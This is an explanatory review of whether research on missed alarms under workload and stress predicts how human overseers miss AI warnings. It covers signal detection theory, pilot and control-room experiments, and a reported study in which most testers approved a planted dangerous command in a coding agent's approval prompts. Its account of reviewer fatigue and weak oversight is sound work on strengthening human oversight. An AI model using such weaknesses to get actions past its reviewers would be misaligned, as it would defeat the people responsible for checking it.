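# Do workload and stress predict which AI warnings human overseers will miss?

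## The question, the terms and the argument to be tested

People who supervise machines rely on alarms and other signals to know when to step in. Psychologists and engineers have long studied how operators of aircraft, power stations and chemical plants respond to these signals. In some conditions of high workload and stress, operators respond to fewer of them or respond more slowly. People now also supervise artificial intelligence. They check flagged outputs, read alerts from monitoring software, and allow or refuse actions proposed by AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task through many steps of their own. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines such oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene when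 professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. It is an open question whether the research on alarms predicts where that oversight will fail.

An alarm is a signal from a technical system that a condition may require a person to act. An AI warning is any signal that a person should check an AI system's output or action. A common kind is the approval prompt, a request for a person to allow or refuse a single action.

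### Two people at two screens

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, put 92 people, mostly young chemical engineers in training, in charge of a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. In the hardest of three scenarios, a control failure in the heat-recovery section threatens to overheat the reactor. The operator has to control the cooling water by hand and hold the reactor's temperature down for 18 minutes, during a flood of alarms. Suppose a pressure alarm comes in from the methanol tank, at the other end of the plant. It is less important than the reactor problem but still needs a response. The operator may not notice it, may silence it along with the rest, or may respond only after the pressure has dropped too far.

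In its manual mode, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks the programmer for approval before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked this way. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it and 910 let it through, which is a catch rate (the share of truly wrong or dangerous items that a reviewer stops) of 13.6%. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic had a reason to welcome a low catch rate, because it published the figures to explain why an automated check would replace most of the prompts. The testers also had no project of their own to lose.

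### Workload, stress, arousal and fatigue

It is tempting to say that both of these people were overloaded, or stressed, or tired, as if the words were interchangeable.

Workload is the demand of a task relative to the mental capacity a person has for it. The same queue of twenty alerts is a heavier load for a trainee than for a veteran. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, collected 68 definitions and found none that the whole field accepts, though most compare a task's demands with a person's limited resources.

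Stress is the bodily and mental reaction to demands or threats that a person appraises as taxing. Staal (2004), in *Stress, Cognition, and Human Performance*, a review for NASA, adopts the psychologist McGrath's definition, in which stress depends on how a person perceives a demand, their ability to cope with it and the importance of coping. A person can therefore fail at a very hard puzzle without any stress if succeeding doesn't matter to them, so Staal doubts that a demand is enough on its own to count as a stressor. He also reports the researcher Gaillard's distinction between mental load and stress. Under mental load a person mobilises extra energy, finishes the task and returns to normal, whereas under stress the activation exceeds what the task needs, does not improve performance and hinders recovery.

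"Stress" can have a different meaning in the control-room literature. Rey-Becerra, Tegtmeier and colleagues (2026) explain in *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* that the international standard ISO 10075-1 uses "mental stress" for everything outside a person that affects them mentally, good or bad, and "mental strain" for the effect inside the person. A control-room study of "stress" may therefore be a study of task demands.

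Arousal is the nervous system's general level of activation, from sleep to full alertness. Rey-Becerra and colleagues separate energetic arousal, which runs from tired to lively, from tense arousal, which runs from calm to nervous. An absorbing game can raise energetic arousal without any threat. *Designing Task-Induced Arousal* (2026) describes a task with a similar aim, which was expected to raise workload and arousal without necessarily putting anyone in a threatened or strongly unpleasant state.

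Fatigue is the loss of energy and readiness for effort that builds up during work. It can come from too much work, which researchers call active fatigue, or from too little, which they call passive fatigue. Six dispatchers at a German energy company described both to Rey-Becerra and colleagues. Their attention sagged during long, quiet stretches of watching, and then a network failure made everything happen at once. They found the sudden change from calm to pressure especially exhausting. A dispatcher can therefore be worn out at the end of a shift even if the workload was low for nearly all of it.

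*Development and validation of the socio-evaluative N-back task* (Haucke, Golde and Heinzel, 2025) reports an experiment that varied stress while keeping the pace and difficulty of a memory task the same. The 57 participants watched a series of numbers and pressed a button whenever a number matched the one three places earlier. In the stress condition, two observers watched them over a live video link, with the numbers laid over the observers' faces, and participants received written and spoken criticism of their performance. In the control condition, the observers turned their backs and participants received no criticism. Skin conductance, a measure of bodily arousal that rises with sweat-gland activity, went up by 0.7 of a standard deviation in the stress condition. Accuracy, scored as the share of matches caught minus the share of non-matches wrongly pressed, fell by 0.06. Speed did not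 change overall.

Haucke and colleagues concede that their separation of stress from workload is imperfect. Faces and criticism also take up attention, so some of the lost accuracy may come from distraction, which is a form of workload. *Wearable Technologies for Mental Workload, Stress, and Emotional State Assessment* uses the same kind of design, with a stress condition that differs from the high-workload condition only in the added stressors. Much of the applied research does not try to separate the two. In the flight simulation reported in *Physiological activation regimes reveal distinct autonomic mechanisms underlying operational performance* (Di Pompeo, Tritto and colleagues, 2026), the "stress" group had to handle radio calls, fuel management and colour-word puzzles on top of the main tasks. Any difference between the groups could be due to stress, the extra work, or both.

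### Four ways to fail

An operator may not notice an alarm, may notice it but ignore it (perhaps because the last ten were false), may respond too late to help, or may respond on time but in the wrong way. The first two are omissions, meaning that nobody responds to a signal that needed a response, and they look identical from the outside. Gaube and colleagues draw a similar distinction for AI between overseers who fail to detect a bad output and overseers who fail to intervene effectively.

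A researcher can recover some of this from the formaldehyde plant's logs. In one scenario, the nitrogen supply to the tank went wrong. Amazu and colleagues recorded how long operators took to switch the nitrogen valve to manual, when they last adjusted it, and how far their setting was from the value in the written procedure. An operator's setting could be right or wrong however quickly they responded. The logs also counted the alarms that operators acknowledged or silenced, which is some evidence that they had noticed them. When no keystroke follows an alarm, a researcher cannot tell from the log whether the operator never heard it or heard it and carried on.

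Lateness can also increase while omissions decrease. In *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026), people did four tasks at once, including watching gauges for faults. As the load increased, their accuracy on the gauges improved slightly, but their responses slowed by 0.37 of a standard deviation from low to moderate load and by a further 0.69 from moderate to high. A researcher could therefore have concluded that load helps or harms performance, depending on whether they counted only misses or measured only speed. In Di Pompeo and colleagues' comparison between groups, the people with the extra tasks also answered more slowly but more accurately.

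The programmer's click is harder to classify. Someone who approves a dangerous command has responded to the prompt but not to the danger in it. Some of the 910 testers may never have read the command. Others may have noticed something odd and approved it anyway, and others may have read it carefully and misjudged it. A record of clicks doesn't show which of these happened, and each needs a different remedy.

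### Hits, misses and the two reasons for a miss

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, helps with part of the sorting. Each output a reviewer sees is either wrong or sound, and the reviewer either flags it or passes it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| Output is sound | False alarm | Correct rejection |

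The theory assumes that every output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, and that wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average. The impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for wrong outputs and one for sound ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out. At d′ = 0 the reviewer cannot tell wrong from sound at all. The criterion, written c, is how strong the impression must be before the reviewer flags anything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the standard formulas to people who check AI-assisted work:

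d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags, and F is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags. The function z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve.

Take two imaginary reviewers, Ruth and Omar, who each check 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Both miss 40 of the 100.

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | d′ | c |
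|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 60 | 40 | 360 | 540 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Omar | 60 | 40 | 18 | 882 | 2.31 | 0.90 |

Ruth and Omar each flag 60% of the faulty outputs, so H is 0.60 for both, and z(0.60) is 0.253. Ruth also flags 40% of the sound outputs. Since z(0.40) is −0.253, her d′ is 0.253 + 0.253, or 0.51, and her criterion is zero. Omar flags only 2% of the sound outputs. Since z(0.02) is −2.054, his d′ is 2.31 and his criterion is 0.90. Ruth misses errors because she can barely tell them from sound outputs, while Omar can tell them apart well but misses errors because he needs a lot of evidence before he flags one.

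If Omar relaxed his criterion to zero, he would catch about 88 of the 100 errors but raise about 112 false alarms. Ruth would have to flag about 667 of the 900 sound outputs to catch as many errors. Telling her to be more careful would mostly produce false alarms; she needs more time, more knowledge or a better display. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues on these grounds that accuracy alone is a poor way to judge people who work with AI, since an AI tool can change how much evidence they require without changing their accuracy.

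Omar's strictness may be sensible. The best threshold for flagging an output is the ratio of sound to wrong outputs, multiplied by the stakes on a sound output (the benefit of passing it plus the harm of a false alarm) and divided by the stakes on a wrong one (the benefit of catching it plus the harm of missing it). With nine sound outputs for each wrong one and equal stakes, he should flag an output only if his impression of it is at least nine times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a sound one. His actual threshold is about eight. If the stakes on a wrong output are fifty times those on a sound one, the best threshold falls to 0.18, and he is far too strict.

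These measures need data that oversight studies often lack. A reviewer who catches all three errors planted as a test has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of planted errors, which gives 3.5 out of 4. The Claude Code study planted only one command per tester, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the same testers refused harmless commands, so we can't tell from it whether they resembled Ruth or Omar.

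An alarm's positive predictive value is the probability that there is a real problem when the alarm sounds. It depends partly on how common real problems are. For example, a monitor might sound for 90% of an agent's harmful actions and 5% of its harmless ones. If one action in ten is harmful, 10,000 actions produce 900 true alarms and 450 false ones, so the positive predictive value is 67%. If one in a hundred is harmful, the same monitor produces 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, and the value drops to 15%.

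### The argument

*Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory*, a study of nuclear power plant operators, links frequent false alarms and competing tasks to overlooked critical alarms, and links the resulting uncertainty to anxiety and stress. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. The two accounts sound alike, but applying the older research to the newer problem requires four premises.

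1. Workload and stress make people miss alarms.
2. Ratings of workload, or skin conductance, reveal that state early enough to forecast the misses.
3. People who review AI work in that state.
4. They miss AI warnings for the same reasons that operators miss alarms.

Conclusion: the evidence about alarms predicts misses in AI review.

The opening premise is a causal claim. Finding that operators miss more warnings on busy days would not be enough to support it, because those days may also bring more false alarms, and operators may have stopped believing the alarms. The nuclear study mentions load and false alarms together, so we can't tell from it which of them causes the misses.

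The premise about measurement depends on when workload is measured. People usually fill in the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that rates workload on six scales, after the task, and *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness* warns that such scores may mix demand with fatigue, effort and frustration. Lachowicz, Wilk and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Cognitive workload across subjective and electrodermal measures in relation to previous-night sleep*, that subjective and electrodermal measures do not necessarily agree. The rest of the argument can still hold if this premise fails. A manager who knows that a reviewer has 300 prompts to get through before lunch might predict trouble without a sensor. But the argument would no longer support a forecast for a particular person at a particular moment.

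Whether AI reviewers are in fact overloaded or stressed is an empirical question about workplaces. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) notes that long periods of monitoring can make oversight jobs monotonous as well as stressful, and monotony is closer to underload. The paper also adopts a list of what an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (which fatigue can undermine), and the motivation to do the job well. A reviewer who lacks the knowledge will still miss errors, even when rested and calm.

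That possibility matters most for the last premise. The 97% approval rate is equally consistent with a tired programmer and with an alert one who has learned that nearly every prompt is harmless and has shifted their criterion accordingly. Gaube and colleagues write that decades of automation research have dealt with similar problems, but that the scale, complexity and opacity of present AI systems create new ones.

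### Three things "predicts" can mean

Suppose an alarm experiment finds that a second task raises the share of missed alarms from 10% to 30%. The finding transfers in direction if reviewers of AI also miss more when they have a second task. It transfers in size if the increase is about as large. It transfers in mechanism if the misses happen for the same reason, for instance because the person never became aware of the signal.

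A manager deciding whether to lighten the workload needs to know only the direction of its effect on missed warnings. Setting a limit on reviews per hour requires knowing the size of the effect, which is hard to carry over from one setting to another even in theory. The testers in the Claude Code study already missed 86% of the dangerous commands, so their miss rate could not triple or rise by another 20 percentage points. Choosing between a louder alert, a shorter shift and a better-informed reviewer requires knowing why reviewers miss warnings, because a louder alert helps someone who did not notice the warning but not someone who read it and misjudged it.

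Even if the same mechanism makes plant operators miss alarms and AI overseers miss warnings, added workload could affect the two groups in opposite ways. If attention lapses both when people have too much to do and when they have too little, an extra task could make a busy plant operator miss an alarm but make a reviewer who has been approving harmless commands all afternoon more alert.

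## Busy people fail to notice alarms

The argument starts from the premise that workload and stress make people miss alarms. Most of the evidence about workload comes from aviation. Giraudet, St-Louis and colleagues (2015) note in *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* that analyses of air safety reports trace a significant number of accidents to pilots who misperceived an audible alarm or did not react to it. The usual explanations are that pilots distrust an alarm that has often been false, or that the noise disturbs them so much that they try to silence it before working out what it means. A third possibility is that a busy pilot never notices the sound. Psychologists call this inattentional deafness, the failure to notice an audible sound because one's attention is on something else.

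### Eleven pilots out of 28

Dehais, Causse and colleagues looked for this effect in a flight simulator (*Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, 2014). Twenty-eight general aviation pilots, who fly outside the airlines and the military, made two landings each. An alarm sounded during both, once when nothing else went wrong and once while the pilot was coping with windshear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction. All 28 pilots noticed the alarm in the calm landing, but 11 of them (39.3%) did not report it or react to it appropriately in the windshear.

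The same pilots heard the alarm without trouble in calm air, so poor hearing can't be the reason. Some may have heard it and decided it could wait, which is harder to rule out.

Experience with the alarm may have helped pilots notice it. Of the 11 who missed it in the windshear landing, only three had already encountered it in the calm landing, so the other eight must have flown the windshear landing first. *The unnoticed zoo* (Utz, Knauss and Carbon, 2022) describes what seems to be the same experiment and reports eight misses among 14 pilots. That fits if half the pilots flew each order, in which case 8 of 14 missed the alarm when the windshear landing came first and 3 of 14 when it came second. Dehais and colleagues recommend training pilots on such cases, but the groups are small, and a gap at least that wide would occur about one time in eight even if the order made no difference.

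### What a demanding task uses up

The leading explanation is load theory, which the psychologist Nilli Lavie developed in the 1990s. As Murphy, Fraenkel and Dalton (2013) explain in *Perceptual load does not modulate auditory distractor processing*, the theory holds that perception has a limited capacity and that people automatically perceive things until that capacity runs out. An easy task leaves spare capacity, which goes to whatever else is around, while a hard task leaves little or none. A person will probably hear the radio while looking for a red sock in a drawer of white ones, but may not while pairing up forty nearly identical black socks.

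The socks are an example of perceptual load, which is how hard it is to pick out what matters from everything a person can see or hear. People can also be busy with their eyes shut, doing sums or remembering a list of instructions. This is cognitive load, or load on working memory, the system that holds information briefly while a person uses it.

Lavie's theory at first held that the two kinds of load have opposite effects. It assumed that working memory keeps track of what is relevant, so people with a lot in mind should be worse at shutting out irrelevant sounds. A pilot with a heavier memory load might therefore detect alarms better (*The effect of working memory load on inattentional deafness during aeronautical decision-making*, 2023). But several experiments found that memory load made people process irrelevant sounds less, according to *High Working Memory Load Impairs Language Processing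 during a Simulated Piloting Task*. Later versions of the theory dropped the idea of opposite effects (*The effects of visual working memory load on detection and neural processing*).

Researchers also disagree about whether sight and hearing draw on the same capacity. In the multiple resource theory of the engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens, two tasks interfere only if they need the same limited resource, so a pilot whose eyes are busy should still hear fairly well. Other researchers argue for a central bottleneck, where everything a person sees or hears competes for the same attention. *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms* considers another possibility, that vision dominates hearing through direct pathways between the two senses. If the bottleneck is central, replacing a visual alarm with an audible one will help less than designers might hope.

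People can miss sounds even when they have no visual task to distract them. Utz and colleagues describe an experiment by Dalton and Fraenkel in which people listened to two conversations at once, one between women and one between men. Partway through, another man passed through the scene, saying for 19 seconds that he was a gorilla. Of the people following the women's conversation, 70% missed him, compared with 10% of those following the men's. This suggests that people are more likely to notice a sound if it resembles what they are already listening to.

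### Missed tones and brain responses

Dehais and colleagues had only one alarm per landing, which is too few to study what happens in a listener's brain. Giraudet and colleagues designed a task in which each person could miss many alarms. Fifteen male students watched clips of a cockpit display, each lasting 2 to 4.5 seconds, and had two seconds after each clip to decide whether the aircraft could land. On easy trials they only had to check that two moving cursors had stopped near the centre. On hard trials the heading, compass correction and wind readings were abnormal, and the students had to work out how much closer to the centre the cursors needed to be. A brief tone sounded during every clip. Four times out of five it was 1900 Hz, and the students were supposed to ignore it. Otherwise it was 1950 Hz, and they had to press a button to report it after making the landing decision. Easy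 and hard trials came in random order, so the students could not prepare for a hard one.

The students missed 3.0% of the targets when they had only the tones to attend to, 21.7% during easy landing trials, and 31.9% during hard ones. The increase from 3.0% to 21.7% is difficult to interpret, because the landing task added a second response that competed with the response to the tones, and because the students did the tones-only session last, when they had had the most practice. Neither problem affects the ten-point difference between easy and hard trials. However, the students may have noticed some of the missed tones and then forgotten them, because they had to remember a tone until the clip had ended and they had decided about the landing.

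False alarms hardly changed, at 3.2% on easy trials and 3.8% on hard ones. When these averages are put into the formulas for sensitivity and criterion, sensitivity (d′) falls from about 2.6 to 2.2 and the criterion rises slightly, from 0.54 to 0.65. The calculation is rough, partly because the false-alarm rate combines responses to the tones with responses to a visual signal. It suggests that the students mostly became worse at telling the target from the other tone, not just more reluctant to press the button.

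The visual signal was a red circle that occasionally flashed during a clip. The students detected 87.7% of the circles on easy trials and 75.0% on hard ones, so the harder task reduced detection of visual alarms at least as much as it reduced detection of audible ones. If the only problem were that vision crowds out hearing, the harder task should not have reduced detection of the red circles.

Giraudet and colleagues also recorded the students' brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Averaging the recordings over many tones reveals characteristic waves. The N100 arrives about a tenth of a second after a sound and reflects early processing in the auditory cortex. The P300 arrives roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds after the sound and is large when a person picks out and evaluates a rare target. The N100 did not change reliably with load. The P300 fell from 6.08 microvolts with the tones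 alone to 1.62 on easy trials and −0.76 on hard ones. On easy trials, students who missed more tones tended to have smaller P300s (a correlation of −0.79). On hard trials, the correlation was weaker and not statistically significant.

The sound therefore seems to have reached the auditory cortex as usual but been lost later, when attention should have singled it out. Missed tones lower the average P300, but the brain's response to the tones that students did report had probably weakened too. If every reported tone had produced a full-sized P300 and every missed tone none, the average on easy trials would have been about 4.9 microvolts, three times the measured average.

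Other experiments have found effects at earlier stages. *Attentional Selection and Allocation to Alarm Signals in Complex Environments* notes that previous studies of missed alarms found a smaller N100 as well as a smaller P300. In *Auditory Figure-Ground Segregation Is Impaired by High Visual Load*, people's brain responses distinguished a patterned sound from background 33 milliseconds after onset when an accompanying visual task was easy, but only after 185 milliseconds when it was hard. Giraudet and colleagues suggest that their own task did not affect the early stage because it was mentally demanding but not especially hard to see. The stage matters for alarm design because a clearer signal may not be enough if attention fails to select the sound. Giraudet and colleagues point out that people in flight simulators miss even salient, realistic alarms.

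*Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness* studied pilots in a real-world setting rather than a simulator, and found that they were manoeuvring more, in difficult phases of flight, when they missed alarms. This is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments provide, because difficult phases differ from easy ones in more than workload.

### Mental arithmetic, clutter and confusable tones

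Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, used simulated air traffic control to separate cognitive load from perceptual load. They varied cognitive load by having twenty students steer either one or two aircraft along a corridor on a radar screen, working out each new heading in their heads. They varied perceptual load by placing either 21 stationary aircraft around the corridor or only a few (five or seven; the paper gives both figures). Some of the stationary aircraft flashed an alert that the student had to click on, but the number of alerts was the same at both levels of perceptual load. Meanwhile, the students listened for a high tone among lower ones.

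Participants missed 2% of the high tones when they had nothing else to do, 28.76% while steering one aircraft, and 46.21% while steering two. Their sensitivity fell, but false alarms did not change. The number of stationary aircraft did not affect the miss rate.

The cognitive effect is large, but two features of the design may have inflated it. The second aircraft always appeared halfway through a scenario, so the heavier load came later. The students also lost points for letting an aircraft stray or missing a flashing alert, but not for missing a tone. Causse and colleagues told them the tones were important, but a student struggling with two aircraft still had a good reason to ignore them.

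The perceptual result is less informative than it looks, because the extra aircraft were stationary and created no extra work, which makes them a mild form of load. They barely affected how many of the flashing alerts the students caught, even though eye-tracking showed that the students did look at the extra aircraft.

Seemingly minor changes to a task can apparently make people miss alarms much more often. An earlier experiment with the same simulator had a far lower miss rate, 6% in its demanding condition. Participants steered one aircraft, and the computer supplied the headings. Causse and colleagues think the mental arithmetic in the later study was the main reason for the difference, because students in that study missed several times as many tones even with a single aircraft.

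The students' pupils were narrower just before a missed tone than before a detected one. This complicates the explanation, because pupils usually widen with mental effort and the students missed more tones when they had more to do, so wider pupils should have preceded the misses. Causse and colleagues suspect brief lapses of attention in the middle of a demanding task. If they are right, the students missed some tones when their minds were briefly disengaged rather than fully occupied.

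*Busy and confused?* (Causse, Parmentier and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger experiment that varied the alarms as well as the work. Sixty people listened for a target tone while doing a simulated aviation task with no, low or high mental load. The target was either the only tone or one of two or three. With no mental load, people missed 0.53% of the targets when there was one tone, 1.11% when there were two and 24.44% when there were three. With three tones and high mental load, they missed 68.64%. The P3b, the part of the P300 most closely tied to targets, shrank as mental load and the number of tones increased.

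People missed 24.44% of the targets even when they had no other work to do. They must have failed to tell the target from the other tones or to remember which one it was, which is different from not noticing a sound. *Busy and confused?* therefore describes two problems that make each other worse. With a lighter workload, people would still miss about a quarter of the targets, and fewer, more distinct alarms might do more good. The formaldehyde plant operators in the study by Amazu and colleagues faced both problems at once.

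### The experiments that found no effect

In Macdonald and Lavie's experiment, which produced the best-known result on perceptual load, people judged a cross on a screen either by the colour of its lines (low load) or by a slight difference in the lines' length (high load), according to Causse and colleagues. An unexpected tone sounded on the last trial. Utz and colleagues report that 21 of 28 people noticed it under low load and seven did under high load.

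Murphy and colleagues then ran four experiments on perceptual load in hearing and found no effect in any of them. In one, 14 people listened for the letter P or T in a rapid string of spoken letters while a different voice said P or T from one side. People responded more slowly when the two voices disagreed, which showed they were processing the voice they were meant to ignore. Load theory predicts that a harder task would reduce this slowdown. Murphy and colleagues made the task harder by using letters that sounded more like the targets, but the slowdown was 36 milliseconds under high load and 35 under low. When another 14 people heard the letters at a faster pace, the slowdown was 34 milliseconds under high load and 33 under low.

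The other two experiments were closer to Macdonald and Lavie's. People judged tones in one ear, either by length alone (low load) or by length and pitch together (high load), and on the final trial a voice in the other ear said "cat". Five of the 20 people under high load failed to recognise the word, as did four of the 20 under low load. When spoken words replaced the tones, five of the 16 people in each group failed to recognise it.

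Macdonald and Lavie made a visual task harder, while Murphy and colleagues made a listening task harder. The second study is therefore not quite a failure to replicate the first, although Utz and colleagues treat it as one. Both results could be correct if a difficult visual task takes attention away from hearing and a difficult listening task does not. That would fit the proposal by Murphy and colleagues that hearing has spare capacity and serves as an early-warning system. It would conflict with a simple version of multiple resource theory, in which a listening task should interfere with hearing an alarm more than a visual task does.

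The experiments by Murphy and colleagues could also have missed a moderate effect. They calculated that 30 people would be enough to detect an effect as large as Macdonald and Lavie's, and they tested more than that. But with 20 people in each group, the "cat" result is compatible with anything from 21 percentage points fewer misses under high load to 31 points more, a range that includes the 17-point increase in the air traffic control study.

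There is a third way to reconcile the results. Causse and colleagues suggest that comparing the lengths of two lines takes mental effort as well as good eyesight, so Macdonald and Lavie may have varied cognitive load without intending to. This is plausible but hard to test, because almost anything that makes a display harder to read also gives people more to think about.

The finding that people miss more sounds when they have more to work out still stands. Giraudet and colleagues found this in the landing task, and evidence from air traffic control and the 60-person experiment also supports it. The dispute is over whether a crowded display or a difficult listening task has the same effect when it requires no extra thought. The number of things on the screen may therefore be a poor guide to when operators will miss alarms, and the number of decisions they have to make a better one.

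### Attempts at a remedy

Making alarms sound rough may help busy people notice them. Rough sounds, such as screams, fluctuate very fast in loudness, between 30 and 150 times a second according to Arnal, Kleinschmidt and colleagues in *The rough sound of salience enhances aversion through neural synchronisation*. They recorded from electrodes inside people's brains and found that rough sounds synchronise a wide network, beyond the auditory areas, that responds to important events from any of the senses. According to AlphaGalileo's *The brain stays tuned, even while asleep*, researchers in Geneva and Paris found that the sleeping brain systematically processes rough sounds, unlike other sounds. *Rough Auditory Alarms Mitigate Inattentional Deafness During Piloting-Like Task* (2026) tested rough alarms in a task with high mental workload and, according to its title, found that they reduce people's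 failure to notice alarms.

This result is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of load theory, which implies that the roughness of a sound should not matter once a hard task has used up all of a person's capacity. Sounds may instead compete with the task for attention, and rough sounds may compete well. The pure tones in the laboratory studies draw attention only weakly, so the miss rates in those studies probably overstate how often people would miss a well-designed alarm.

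Another approach is to train the listener. *Improving auditory alarm sensitivity during simulated aeronautical decision-making* combines computerised working-memory exercises with a weak electric current applied through the scalp. The rationale is that people with more cognitive resources divide their attention better and so should detect more alarms under load. A benefit from memory training alone would be good evidence that limited central capacity causes the misses. A benefit from the combination would be harder to interpret, since either treatment might be responsible. If neither helped, the training could have improved only people's performance on the exercises, so the failure would be weak evidence against the capacity explanation.

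A third option is to send the alarm through several senses at once. Cun, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Multimodal Alarm Design for Attention Allocation in Discrete Monitoring Tasks*, had 22 people work through a simulated take-off with a fixed list of checks. Each run had one alarm, which was a flashing message, a spoken warning or a combination that could include a vibration on the wrist. People had eight seconds to press the correct key, and the alarm repeated throughout. They were told to put alarms ahead of routine checks. The table shows how many alarms got no response.

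| When the alarm came | Flashing message only | The five other kinds together |
|---|---|---|
| During a pause early in the run | 2 of 22 | 3 of 110 |
| Just after an easy routine announcement | 16 of 22 | 0 of 110 |
| Just after a demanding speed check | 0 of 22 | 3 of 110 |
| At the same moment as the speed check | 0 of 22 | 0 of 110 |

At the two busiest moments of the take-off, people missed only 3 of 264 alarms, while in the air traffic control study they missed nearly half. The experiments differed in many ways, but the take-off alarms lasted eight seconds instead of half a second, and people knew that the alarms took priority. A busy person may need an alarm that lasts until they have attention to spare.

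The 16 misses at an easy moment are harder to explain, because load theory doesn't obviously explain why people would overlook a flashing message when they had capacity to spare. Cun and colleagues suggest that people had become less vigilant after finishing a routine step. A low workload can't be the whole explanation, because people had even less to do during the early pause and only two of them missed the message then. They may have relaxed once the hard part was over, or they may have been looking at a different part of the display, since the experiment did not track their eyes. Adding a sound or a vibration eliminated the misses.

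## What stress and long watches add to workload

The pilots who missed an alarm in windshear had more to do than in calm air. In a real aircraft they would probably have been frightened too. Accident records can't show whether fear alone makes people miss alarms, because a crew in trouble usually has too much to do. *Validating Stress Induction for Spaceflight Scenarios* (Nicole, Giguère and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 212 flight crew errors in 12 major airline accidents. A large proportion of the errors involved failures of attention, memory or decision-making, which acute stress and overload both make worse.

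Stress is also hard to separate from workload in interviews. *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory* asked 25 nuclear plant operators about the sources of their stress and sorted the answers into seven categories. All seven are kinds of load, such as complex tasks, emergencies, alarms and night shifts. The paper also cites an estimate that psychological stress accounts for up to 47.48% of the errors in incidents involving human error at nuclear plants. If operators feel stressed mainly because they have too much to do, that figure partly measures overload.

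### Narrowing, arousal and effort

Suppose the operator in the formaldehyde plant is holding down the reactor temperature when the plant manager walks in and stands silently behind her. Her work is the same as before, but she now feels judged. Then the methanol tank's pressure alarm sounds. Psychologists have three main accounts of how stress might affect her response.

In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that people under stress use a narrower range of cues. Later research has generally confirmed this, according to *Tactical Display for Soldiers* (1997), a US National Research Council report on helmet-mounted displays for infantry. If this is right, the operator under stress concentrates on the reactor and loses track of the tank. Her control of the reactor may even improve for a while, because she is ignoring distractions.

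Researchers originally compared the narrowing of attention to the tunnel vision of a pilot about to black out. They changed their minds when experiments showed that more salient cues at the edge of a display could draw people's attention there. The operator would therefore probably miss a faint alarm from the tank, but a striking one could draw her attention, possibly away from the reactor.

A much older idea, usually traced to Yerkes and Dodson's 1908 work, is that performance follows an inverted U, with people doing best at a moderate level of arousal and worse when they are drowsy or frantic. On this view, the manager's arrival would make the operator more likely to catch the alarm if she had been half asleep, and less likely if she was already close to panic.

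The National Research Council calls the inverted-U theory untestable, which is a little strong. The theory helps scientists explain confusing results afterwards but gives a designer or a platoon leader little idea of what will happen next. An experiment that compares a calm condition with a stressful one gives only two points, and any two points fit somewhere on an inverted U. Researchers can explain an improvement by placing people on the left of the curve, or a decline by placing them on the right. They could test the theory by comparing three or more levels of arousal, measuring arousal separately from performance, and predicting in advance where the peak should be.

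The Council prefers a 1989 model by the psychologists Hancock and Warm, in which the top of the curve is flat. People can tolerate a range of stress without performing worse, and they begin to fail when they have too much or too little stimulation. The model treats the task itself as the main source of stress, with noise, heat and fatigue adding to it. But the Council concedes that the model does not show where any individual will start to fail, so the plant manager still couldn't use it to decide whether to leave the room.

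The third account is that people under stress often try harder, and protect the task they think matters most by neglecting other tasks. The operator would keep the reactor steady but respond late to the tank, or not at all, and she would be more tired afterwards. A researcher who measured only the reactor temperature would conclude that stress had done no harm.

Narrowing and effort are hard to tell apart, partly because narrowing can be a way to save effort. The Council describes ignoring irrelevant cues as a common tactic for coping with stress. An experiment could separate the two by giving the tank a quiet alarm but telling operators that the tank takes priority over the reactor. Operators should still respond to the alarm if people lose whatever they consider less important, but should miss it if people lose whatever is less salient.

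### Adding stress without adding work

The ideal experiment would give everyone the same work, put some people under stress, and count the alarms each group missed. Haucke and colleagues came close to this, and found that being watched and criticised made people slightly less accurate at a memory task. But participants had no other task, so the result shows how stress affects a person's main job, not whether it makes them miss a secondary alarm.

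*Impact of acute psychosocial stress on attentional control in humans* describes an experiment that is closer to alarm detection. People did an "oddball" task, picking out rare targets among more common stimuli, before and after a session of arithmetic. One group did the arithmetic under social stress, and the control group solved the same problems without it. Only the stressed group was less accurate afterwards. Mental fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since both groups did the same arithmetic. The arithmetic was also over by then, so it was no longer competing with the oddball task.

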